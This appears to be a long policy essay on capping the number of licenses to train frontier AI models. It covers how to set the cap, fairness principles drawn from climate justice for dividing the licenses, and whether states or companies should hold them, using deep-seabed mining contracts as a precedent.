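Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a license, so governments would have to monitor data centers, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They expected licensing to gain governments a few years at most.

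They also expected it to entrench a few companies. Thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws, and every employer using the same screening model could reject the same job applicant. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

The argument about cost has become stronger. The recent estimate for frontier models is a sixfold fall each year, much faster than the 44-fold fall over seven years, which works out to about 1.7-fold a year.

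In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect highly capable models to be widely available. They now call advanced AI transformative and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they want a broad set of defenses beyond alignment and non-proliferation, with much more work on society's resilience to attacks and accidents.

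Scher and colleagues come closest to a direct reply. They agree that falling costs would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, which is why they would ban research into better algorithms. Supporters of licensing can't give the same answer, because licensees would keep discovering better methods and some of these would leak. But they can argue that licensing that works for only a few years is still worthwhile if those years are the most dangerous, and that monitoring is practical for now. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare.

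Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience could protect society against every cheap attack, and give biological weapons as a possible example. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* for regulating development itself, because the cyberattacks of summer 2026 came from unreleased models.

Supporters of a cap have a weaker reply to the charge that it entrenches the leading companies. They can say that a few companies already lead and that a license would at least attach conditions to their position. But a licensing regime without a cap could attach the same conditions to any number of companies. A cap therefore needs its own justification, and states should be able to show how they arrived at the number.

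### Working out a number

States could set a cap for the next 18 months, for example, by finding the fewest licensees that would be acceptable and the most they could safely oversee.

Those choosing the cap first decide the minimum number of licensees. They need at least three if they want two rivals to remain whenever inspectors suspend one. Geopolitics might lead to the same number, with one licensee from the United States, one from China and one that neither controls. If an important state would leave the treaty because the number is so low, the minimum has to rise, because that state's developers would continue without inspectors.

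Inspection capacity is one limit on the number of licenses. Suppose the licensing body can hire 200 qualified inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing accept. If it assigns 20 to look for unlicensed training and needs 30 for each licensee, it can oversee six licensees.

Tolerated risk sets another. If the licensees' risks are independent, the earlier formula for total risk can be rearranged to give the largest number of licensees, n:

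n ≤ ln(1 − R) / (t × ln(1 − p))

Here R is the total risk the states will accept, t is the number of months, and p is each licensee's monthly risk. With R at 10%, t at 18 and p at 0.1%, the result is 5.9, which allows five licensees. The cap should then be between three and five.

The range is sensitive to p and to how much of the risk comes from causes that affect all developers at once:

| Monthly risk per licensee | Risk ceiling, independent risks | Risk ceiling, half the risk shared | Range for the cap, independent risks | Range for the cap, half shared |
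|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 11 | 22 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 4 | None | 3 to 4 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | None | None |

Where the table has no range, the ceiling on licenses is below the floor, so states would have to slow the licensees down, accept more risk or license nobody. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and people who would license a few developers is about which row of the table is accurate. Nobody can yet measure p well enough to settle this, so the number of inspectors is a firmer limit on the number of licenses.

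Politics would narrow the range further. If the United States and China insisted on equal numbers and other states got one license, the number of licensees could only be three or five. In the example, the total risk would be 5.3% with three licensees and 8.6% with five. With five, the United States and China would each have a second licensee, so a leader who wanted to misuse AI could not rely on winning over a single company. That seems worth the extra risk if p is 0.1%, but not if p is 0.2%, which would raise the total risk with five licensees to 16%.

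States could limit the harm from a low cap in other ways. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Selling weights would make theft easier, so cheap access looks like the better condition for a license.

The treaty also needs a rule for changing the cap. As costs fell, more applicants would qualify, and a fixed number of licenses would protect the first licensees from them. States could review the cap every year and add a license if the inspectors had a spare team, no licensee had hidden a serious incident, and the estimated total risk stayed within the limit. They could lower the cap by not reissuing a license when it expired. The cap could lapse after three years unless the states renewed it, so its supporters would have to defend it again.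 Licensees should have no vote, because they profit from keeping others out.

### Counting who is in control

Five licensed companies may not all be independent of one another. A government can order all the companies on its territory to cooperate, and the American government has already taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. Investors and suppliers can have similar power over companies. Google owns DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic, and rents computing power to Anthropic. Hausenloy and colleagues noted in 2023 that almost all AI companies worked with cloud providers, and a provider could stop a licensee's training by threatening to withdraw its chips.

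Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of participants. Suppose five equal licensees include three American companies and two Chinese ones. The effective number is 5 when counted by company, but 1 / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.9, when counted by state. If three of the five rent their chips from the same cloud provider and the other two each use a different one, the effective number of providers is about 2.3.

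A treaty could set a minimum for each of these counts. It could also refuse a second license to companies that share a controlling investor, and bar cloud providers from cutting off a licensee without the licensing body's consent.

States should count independent owners and governments when they set the floor, because two companies with the same owner provide only one independent check on everyone else. They should count separate training operations when they set the ceiling, because each of those companies can have an accident and needs its own inspectors.

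## Principles of fairness for dividing a few licenses

Choosing among qualified developers under a cap requires a principle for comparing their claims, and the AI literature offers few. Chesterman (2025) observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that people usually discuss how to get AI's benefits while limiting its risks, and less often who will win and who will lose. Climate philosophers have gone much further with the similar problem of how to divide the limited amount of carbon the world can safely emit.

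### What a license gives its holder

A licensee gets the right to develop frontier models, power over the people who come to depend on them, and the income from selling them. The licensee also exposes everyone else to the risk of an accident. Only a few developers can have the right to develop, but a tax could spread the income over any number of people. A country such as Peru bears the risk whether or not one of its companies has a license. At most, it could get a vote on how much risk to allow, or payment for bearing it.

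*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two inventions whose contrast shows that the benefits of a technology can be shared widely even when the right to develop it is not. In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design for free, so it soon protected drivers everywhere.

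Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from a claim to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think people probably have that claim too. The seat belt example is less helpful for thinking about power, because a carmaker that copied the belt no longer needed Volvo, whereas a hospital that uses a frontier model needs the licensee's cooperation every day.

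### The carbon budget

In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) starts from an estimate that humanity could emit just under half a trillion more metric tons of carbon and still have a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Many activists and philosophers would divide such a budget equally, which would have given each of the seven billion people alive in 2012 about 70 tons.

Caney favors global equality but rejects applying it to emission permits alone. He thinks a fair share is a share of everything that matters to people's lives, so someone with fewer permits may still be treated fairly if they have more of something else. Permits are also only a means to an end. If one person may emit a ton and another only three-quarters of a ton, but the second has equipment that produces the same energy with lower emissions, the second is no worse off. Solar panels could also make up for having fewer permits.

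Much of this applies to AI. A patient can benefit from a model that analyzes her X-ray even if another country trained it, and a state with cheap, reliable access to the best models could have most of the benefits of a license without holding one.

One of the exceptions Caney allows is relevant here. Most people think it would be wrong to give some citizens fewer votes and compensate them with money, because equal votes express equal standing. Caney thinks emission permits have no comparable significance and groups them with holidays and restaurant meals. Frontier licenses seem to be partly like votes and partly like permits, because money or access can replace the income from a license but can't as easily replace the power it gives.

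Licenses also differ from carbon permits in two ways, one that makes fair division easier and one that makes it harder. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) points out that carbon is zero-sum, since any unit one person emits is unavailable to everyone else. A trained model can serve every country at once, so a country without a license need not go without AI. But licenses are harder to divide. Negotiators can settle a dispute over carbon by taking a few tons off one country's share. Eight licenses would be one for every billion people or so, and a license can't be split into fractions as a carbon allowance can.

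### Equal shares, per person or per state

The argument for equal shares per person is that no one has a better claim than anyone else to something nobody owns. Caney discusses Steve Vanderheiden's version, which applies this argument to the atmosphere because it lies outside every state's borders. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea applies a related idea in international law, the common heritage of mankind, to the minerals of the deep seabed. No state may claim these minerals, and companies may mine them only for the benefit of humanity as a whole.

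The principle that seabed minerals are the common heritage of humankind needs adapting for frontier models, because developers build models rather than find them. But everyone shares the danger. If states agree to accept a total risk of 10%, each licensee uses up part of that allowance, much as a factory uses up part of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon.

Caney's objection to Vanderheiden also applies to this version. The global commons also include fish stocks, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum, so someone who believes in equal shares of common resources should want equal shares of their combined value, which doesn't require equal shares of each one. The seabed rules don't give everyone a mine. A company that applies for a contract normally has to propose an area big enough for two operations of equal value, and an international authority reserves one of them for itself or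 for developing countries.

The case for giving every state an equal share rests on the legal equality of sovereign states, each of which has one vote in the UN General Assembly and may refuse to sign a treaty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty, and equal shares would be the most direct way to show that respect. But Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion, so equal shares would give Tuvalu well over 100,000 times as much per person.

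A government may also withhold its share from the people it represents. Caney borrows the economist James Tobin's example of parents who receive vouchers for their children's education because they might spend cash on themselves. This problem is mild for permits but severe for licenses, since a government could use a frontier model to watch and control its own citizens.

### The worst off, and enough for everyone

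According to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "priority view", benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, which gives this view obvious force. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference.

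Giving a very poor country a license would still be strange, because the country would need a large cluster, scarce researchers and strong security to use it, and spending the same money on vaccines would do more good. The country could sell the license, but then the treaty would in effect be distributing money. Caney credits John Broome and Andrew Williams with this point about tradable permits. Priority to the worst off is therefore a good guide to who should receive the income from licenses, but little help in deciding who should develop frontier AI.

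In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, and that some having more is not a problem in itself. This principle, known as sufficiency, suits a tight cap better than any form of equality, because states could license three developers and still be fair to everyone else as long as the regime secured a decent minimum of health care and education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar argument from human rights, and add that the minimum may rise because people can reasonably expect more from a society with better technology.

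They also identify the main weakness of sufficiency, which is that people have no further claim once their basic needs are met. If AI made the licensees' home countries a hundred times richer and everyone else slightly more comfortable, the others would have no grounds for complaint under sufficiency. It is also unclear what "enough" security would mean for a state whose neighbor had a license.

### What developers have earned and what they owe

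Companies that already build frontier models can argue that they deserve licenses because they took the financial risk and did the work. The classic form of this argument is John Locke's 17th-century claim that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them. But Locke also required that "enough, and as good" be left for others. A cap on licenses makes that condition impossible to meet, because every license that goes to an established company is one that nobody else can have.

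Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would also question how much of the work belongs to the company. Developers draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded universities and vast amounts of other people's writing. Robert Nozick objected that people do not owe anything merely because a public good benefits them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) extends the point to governments, arguing that a country that hosts a leading AI company is not the only one with a legitimate claim on its profits.

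Past investment may justify a reward, but the reward need not be a license. States could reimburse the company or let it keep selling its existing models. In climate policy, grandfathering would give past emitters larger shares. Governments have favored it much more than philosophers have, and Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) defends a limited form because heavy emitters face higher costs when they have to change. Knight does not think that emitting carbon in itself creates an entitlement. An AI company that lost its business overnight could make the same argument about costs, which would support a transition period better than a permanent license.

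Historical responsibility supports the opposite conclusion. Rich countries have used up much of the carbon budget, so many people think they should get less of what remains. In *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, McLaughlin defends equal emission shares against critics like Caney, partly by arguing that equal shares can express the wrong done by countries that took too much.

It is harder to say what AI developers have used up, since training a model in 2024 did not reduce how much anyone else could train. The leading companies have exposed other people to danger, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, but refusing them licenses on that basis would remove the developers with the most experience of what goes wrong. A more useful version of the principle would make them compensate others. Hickey argues in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*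 that people who use more than their entitlement of the atmosphere must either cut back or share the benefits fairly. Every licensee under a cap would have more than an equal share of the right to develop, so on this view each would owe something to everyone else from the first day.

### Safety and consent

Aristotle thought the best flutes should go to the best flute players, whatever their birth or wealth, because flutes are for playing well. By the same reasoning, licenses should go to the developers who can use them most safely. This is probably the most persuasive principle for allocating the right to develop frontier AI, since a bad choice would harm everyone.

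Awarding licenses to the safest applicants favors those who are already ahead. Developers learn to secure and test frontier models by having them, and American export controls make that harder for Chinese developers. Inspectors would also find it much easier to judge whether an applicant was safe enough than to rank five good ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses safety only as a pass mark. It proposes certifying countries, with certified states refusing to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones. The number of certificates is not capped, so certifying one state does not prevent another from being certified.

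Trager and colleagues also write that all states have a stake in how AI is governed but that "presently not all have meaningful representation and input." Their complaint reflects a maxim from Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. The maxim applies to AI because the technology might kill everyone.

If every state had to approve every license, however, the most fearful or most opportunistic state could block the whole regime. A treaty could require every state's consent only on the questions where it matters most. *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, a later chapter by Caney, separates the question of how much climate harm to prevent from that of who should pay for it. Similarly, all states could vote on the total risk and the cap, and leave the choice of licensees to a smaller body.

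Posner takes a stricter view of consent in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*. He thinks a treaty is feasible only if every state judges itself better off with it than with no treaty. This rule protects weak states from a bad deal, but it gives the strongest states most of the bargaining power because they lose the least if talks fail.

### Eight licenses, divided three ways

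Several of these principles call for proportional shares. For example, suppose there are six world regions and eight licenses, which is more than the caps of three to six worked out earlier.

Licenses can't be split, so regional shares have to be rounded. The Sainte-Laguë method, which some parliaments use to turn votes into seats, divides each region's share by 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The eight largest results across all regions each earn a license. If shares are based on population, for example, the rest of Asia and Oceania has 42%, which gives 42, 14, 8.4 and 6. Africa has 19%, which gives 19 and 6.3. Africa gets the last license because 6.3 is larger than 6.

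| Region | Population | Licenses | GDP | Licenses | AI compute | Licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 0 | 26% | 2 | 72% | 6 |
| China | 17% | 1 | 17% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Europe | 9% | 1 | 25% | 2 | 6% | 0 |
| Rest of Asia and Oceania | 42% | 3 | 21% | 2 | 9% | 1 |
| Africa | 19% | 2 | 3% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Rest of the Americas | 9% | 1 | 8% | 1 | 2% | 0 |

The population and GDP shares are rounded figures for 2025, based on United Nations and International Monetary Fund estimates. Europe includes Russia, and GDP is at market exchange rates. The compute shares for the United States and China come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks where AI chips have ended up since 2022.

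Epoch AI does not divide the remaining 18% among regions. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's compute in 2031 and that countries other than the United States and China will have another 11%. Dividing the 18% in the same proportion gives Europe about 6%. The split of the other 12%, most of it to Asia, is a guess. Europe narrowly misses a license, since any region with more than about 6.5% would take one from the United States.

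China gets one license by all three measures, but the United States gets anywhere from none to six, and Africa gets two or none. Most of the outcome therefore depends on which measure negotiators choose. The rounding rule has a smaller effect. The D'Hondt method, which divides each share by 1, 2, 3 and so on, favors large shares and would give the United States a seventh license by compute.

None of the columns is easy to defend. Allocating by population comes closest to equal shares per person, but it would give three of the eight licenses to Africa and the Americas outside the United States, which have none of the sixteen developers considered earlier. The United States, home of most of the strongest applicants, would get nothing and would almost certainly not sign, which illustrates Posner's point. If the Americas counted as one region, they would get one license, which the United States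 would have to share with Brazil, Mexico and the rest of the region.

Dividing licenses by GDP does not closely match any of the principles. GDP roughly indicates which regions could afford to use a license, and the major powers would probably find a division based on it easiest to accept. That is a reason to expect a treaty to use something similar, but it does little to show that the division is fair.

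Compute is the least fair basis for dividing licenses, because shares of it partly reflect one government's policy. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of AI chips by number but only around 10% of computing capacity, since export controls have left it relying on weaker chips. Dividing licenses by compute would therefore entitle the United States to a larger share because of its own export controls. It would also reward smuggling, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute.

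The measure is also easy to manipulate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead of location and leaves out smuggled ones, which reduces China's share to just over 5% at the end of 2025. At that level China would get no license. A state that expected licenses to be divided by compute would also buy chips as fast as it could. According to 何, the United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so its share would grow during the negotiations.

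### When a fair share is less than one license

If licenses were divided by population, the United States would be due about a third of one. States could deal with fractions like this by taking turns, drawing lots or paying compensation.

Rotation suits the presidency of a committee better than it suits frontier AI licenses. If the 193 members of the United Nations took one-year turns with eight licenses, each would hold one about every 24 years. A year is far too little time to build a frontier laboratory, and a licensee near the end of its term would be tempted to rush a training run. Its staff would also keep what they had learned, so after a few rounds many more groups would know how to build a frontier model than the cap was meant to allow.

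A lottery has better philosophical support. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote Broome's view that stronger claims need more satisfaction, but "weaker claims require some satisfaction". When a good can't be divided, Broome thinks a chance of getting it can provide some satisfaction, with a larger chance for a stronger claim. In theory, this fits licenses well.

If each of the eight licenses went to a region at random, with chances in proportion to population, the United States would have a 29% chance of getting at least one and China a 78% chance. The treaty would achieve little unless both states took part, but both would get a license in only about 22% of draws. States could more safely use a lottery to choose among applicants with similar claims, after making sure that no essential party would be left out.

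Compensation fits the largest number of principles. Nozick, who opposed redistribution, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who forbid a risky activity for their own protection should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. A qualified developer denied a license so that total risk stays low is in a similar position. Caney's account also supports compensation, because he thinks a gain in one good can make up for a loss of another.

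Negotiating licenses together with chips, trade and access to models may also help states reach agreement. Caney recalls that the treaties to protect the ozone layer succeeded by combining limits on the harmful gases with money and substitute technologies for developing countries, and with a threat of trade restrictions. In climate talks, Brazil, South Africa, India and China have opposed dividing emissions without regard to development. Negotiators who tried to settle licenses first would probably meet the same opposition.

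### Whether fairness is only about benefits

All this might suggest that experts should choose the safest developers and diplomats should then share out the income. People who never hold a license could still get medicine, education and money from AI, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's main claim is only that everyone should benefit materially. This approach would also avoid giving a license to a region that has no one to use it.

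Fairness depends on who holds the licenses as well as who receives the benefits, because a promise of benefits is worth less when whoever made it can withdraw it at will. Even if all the applicants were equally safe and the winners would pay all their profits into a world fund, India would surely mind if all the licensees were American, and with good reason. If its hospitals depended on an American model, they could lose access through an order like the one that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and India would have no part in the decision.

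Caney's comparison with votes explains why more money would not fully solve this problem. A citizen without a vote has a complaint even if the government treats her generously. An unlicensed state has a similar but weaker complaint, because no regime with a cap could give every state a license. The state can reasonably ask for a say in the rules and for licensees that do not all answer to the same government.

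Safety should still limit how far states go to meet that demand. In the earlier example, five licensees with a monthly risk of 0.1% each produced a total risk of 8.6%. Suppose states replace one of them with a developer from a region that would otherwise have none. If the newcomer's monthly risk is 1%, the total rises to 22%, and people in its own region bear the extra danger along with everyone else. If its monthly risk is 0.12%, the total rises only to 8.9%, a small increase that seems worth accepting for a regime that more states could support.

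Inspectors cannot yet tell which of these two newcomers is safer. They can reject an applicant that leaves its model weights unprotected or hides its accidents, but picking the safest of the rest would be mostly guesswork. Whoever makes the final choice will then rely on something else, such as nationality, familiarity or size. It would be better for the states to agree openly on how to weigh such factors than to choose on those grounds and call it a safety decision.

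## Whether states or companies hold the licenses

A rule for dividing licenses among states does not specify who in each state would hold them. Only states can sign a treaty, but nearly all frontier developers are companies. The choice of holder affects who pays for an accident, whom inspectors can visit, who controls military use, and what happens when a government changes.

### Four possible holders

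| Holder | Who pays for harm | Whom inspectors visit | Who controls military use | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that runs the project | The state | A state laboratory | The state | The new leader takes over the models |
| A state that passes the license to companies | The state, which can try to recover the money from the company | The company and its national regulator | The state, through the terms it sets | The new government can pick another company |
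| A company with a sponsoring state | The company, then perhaps the sponsor | The company | The company, unless its government overrules it | The sponsor can withdraw |
| A public-private partnership | The partners, as their contract provides | The joint facility | Usually the leading government | Partners may renegotiate or leave |

A state that runs its own project can raise taxes to pay for damage and can't escape the bill by going bankrupt. It would also be the hardest license holder to inspect, because it could call any part of the laboratory a defense site. Whoever took power next would take over the models too. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, until President Roosevelt died. Truman then had less than four months before the first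 bomb fell on Japan.

Governments would also have to acquire a project to run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that buying the leading American companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing them.

A state could instead hold the license and pass it to a company, much as governments receive international fishing quotas and divide them among their boats. This suits a treaty that gives the United States and China equal numbers of licenses, since each would choose its own developers. But a president could then take a license away from a company that had annoyed the White House and give it to a friendlier one. Anthropic would be at risk because it is already in court with the Defense Department.

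If the company holds the license itself, its government can't give the license to a rival but can still withdraw its sponsorship. The company's independence therefore depends partly on how easily it could find another sponsor. Deep seabed mining has long used this arrangement.

### Contracts for the deep seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention lets both states and companies apply for contracts to explore the seabed beyond national waters. A company or public agency needs a sponsoring state, while a government can apply in its own name. The International Seabed Authority (2026), based in Jamaica, issues the contracts. It had 172 members in March, but the United States has not joined.

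A sponsoring state must use its own laws to make the contractor follow the rules. If it has adopted suitable laws and enforced them with reasonable care, it does not have to pay for damage the contractor causes. An international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, confirmed this in 2011, after the Pacific island state of Nauru worried that sponsoring a company might cost more than it could afford. The court held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, partly to stop companies from registering wherever the rules were weakest.

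This leaves victims uncompensated when the sponsor has met its obligations and the company can't pay. If an AI company with $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, the victims would bear the other $450 billion. The court suggested that a trust fund could cover such losses. Fifteen years later, the Authority's members still had not agreed on liability rules for mining, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*. An AI treaty would do better to make the sponsor pay whatever the company can't, at least up to a fixed sum. Small states might then need insurance or partners before they could sponsor a company.

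The Convention also gave special treatment to early investors. A state or company could register as a "pioneer investor" if it had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining before 1983, with a later deadline for developing countries. Seven registered, all of them governments or government-backed organizations. The main Western consortia stayed out, and several got licenses under national laws instead. The seven pioneers signed the Authority's first exploration contracts in 2001 and 2002. All seven contracts were still in force in January 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026), and six of the holders had applied for a third five-year extension.

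Rich countries had refused to join under the Convention's original terms. Among other things, these limited production and required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, which members would help to finance. A 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the forced sales, required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures, and reduced fees. It also let groups of states with major interests block decisions in the Authority's council and guaranteed a seat for the world's largest economy. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate never gave its approval.

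### Who holds the seabed contracts today

The Authority's list shows 31 exploration contracts at the end of January 2026:

| Holder's or sponsor's country | Contracts | Held directly by the government | In areas reserved for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| India | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| France, Germany, Japan, Britain | 2 each | 0 | 0 |
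| Poland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore, Tonga | 1 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Joint organization of Russia, Cuba and four eastern European states | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Governments hold nine contracts in their own names, and public bodies hold more than half of the other 22. States and companies can therefore hold the same kind of contract under one treaty. An AI treaty could also let each state choose whether to hold a license itself or have a company hold it, provided that inspectors had the same access either way.

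Small island states have used the areas that applicants give up for developing countries, but so have larger players. China qualifies as a developing country, so the state-owned China Minmetals has a reserved area. The contractors that Nauru and Tonga sponsor are subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. If an AI treaty reserved a license for poorer countries, a leading American developer might well set up a subsidiary in one of them to get a second license.

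A country can also have a contract but no means of using it. Marawa, the contractor that Kiribati sponsors, relied on an outside company for services until that arrangement ended in March 2025. Marawa asked the Authority to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner, and it was still looking in December. If AI licenses were capped, an idle license would keep out a developer that could use it.

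Confirmation of sponsorship has also lagged behind changes of ownership. UK Seabed Resources, which holds two contracts, had passed to a new owner, Glomar Minerals, by October 14, 2025, after its parent company went bankrupt. It did not receive confirmation that Britain would remain its sponsor until November 28. The six-week gap mattered little because the company was not yet mining, but an AI developer could train a model or copy its weights in that time. A developer's license should therefore be suspended when its ownership changes, until the sponsor and the licensing body approve the new owner.

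If a sponsor withdraws, the contractor normally has six months to find another. This protects the contractor from a change of government, but a similar rule for AI could lead states to compete to offer developers the easiest terms. A treaty could limit the choice of sponsor to states where the developer has its headquarters or most of its computing power.

### The American permits

The Metals Company's subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, but the company has not applied to it for permission to mine. In 2025 another subsidiary, TMC USA, asked the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permits to explore and mine many of the same areas under a 1980 American law. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) explains the dispute over whether such permits are legal under international law.

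The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was breaking its contracts. Two of the subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled in July 2026 that the inquiry could continue but that the Authority had to treat the subsidiaries fairly. Later that month the Authority's council extended the Nauru-sponsored contract for five years because the subsidiary holding it had met the renewal criteria.

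NOAA certified TMC USA's exploration application, a step toward a license that conservation groups are challenging in court, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company expected a decision on its license and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

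Other companies have also applied to the United States. Their claims in the main Pacific mining zone now cover about half as much area as the Authority has designated for mining there, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap with the Authority's contracts and reserved areas. Nobody has begun commercial mining under either system.

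An AI treaty could close one of these gaps by making a license bind the whole corporate group, so that a licensee would lose its license if any affiliate trained a frontier model outside the regime. A powerful state that stays out would be much harder to deal with. The 1994 concessions were designed largely to bring in the United States, and 32 years later it is considering issuing its own permits. Negotiators should be wary of weakening an AI treaty for a government that has not committed to joining.

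### Certifying states instead of companies

The proposal by Trager and colleagues to certify states would put more of the burden on national regulators. An International AI Organization would check whether each state had adopted common standards and could enforce them. To be certified, a state might have to require national licenses for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

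Certified states could refuse to export chips to uncertified states and refuse to import products that contain those states' AI. Aviation already works similarly. A United Nations agency audits national aviation regulators, and if the United States finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines. To get a certificate, a state might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. Violators would then be punished automatically, so governments would not have to find the political will each time.

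National regulators would oversee their own companies, so OpenAI would not have to show its secrets to inspectors from countries with rival developers. Small states could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommend that Britain similarly rely on credible foreign regulators but keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

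The disadvantage is that China and the United States would each have to trust the other's regulators to judge the other's companies. Trade sanctions would also be weak against either country, because each has a large home market and other countries would be reluctant to give up its models. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version of the agreement could unravel if one key state left.

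The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes any AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services. In a licensing treaty, this exemption would let a defense ministry train a model that a company had been refused permission to train. States may insist on secrecy about how they use models in war, but training above the threshold should require a license no matter who does it.

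Certification could still be useful as a condition for sponsoring a company. For example, a certified state might be allowed two licensees, with international inspectors checking both the companies and the national regulator.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield suggests that the US government, its allies and leading Western companies develop frontier AI together. The allies would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU members. Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter jet program, in which a private company leads the work and allied governments share the cost. Partners belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they pay and how much technology they receive.

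The project would begin with a pilot and move to larger clusters if the pilot succeeded. Its data centers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Partners could use the models remotely, or licensed organizations in their countries could receive the weights. Over time, the partnership might get first claim on the most advanced chips, which would draw the remaining private projects into it without a formal ban.

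Belfield compares this plan with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Its advantages depend heavily on the allies having some influence, but Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting them. The allies would protect their interests mainly by threatening to leave and take their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment with them.

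That threat would be weaker once the allies had handed over their contributions. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies would need access guaranteed by a treaty that a new president could not easily abandon. A licensing treaty should also make every partner liable for the full cost of an accident, so that victims would not have to work out which partner was at fault.

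The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, though it might later agree to monitoring that could reassure China. If a global treaty gave the partnership a license, the other parties should count the partnership as American-controlled, however many countries belonged to it. Several smaller states could also share a license without a dominant partner.

### Letting the world buy shares

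Bostrom would keep developers as companies and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, with any one country limited to perhaps 20% of a company. Shareholders would receive profits and votes, while the host government would still regulate safety. Bostrom thinks that established property rights may hold up better than a new international institution, and that China might race a little less hard if it owned part of the leading developer.

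Even if many people owned a company, a few of them could hold much of the control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, which could go to founders and other key parties, carry 1,000. If a company had a billion ordinary shares and a million special ones, the holders of the special shares would own 0.1% of the company but have half the votes.

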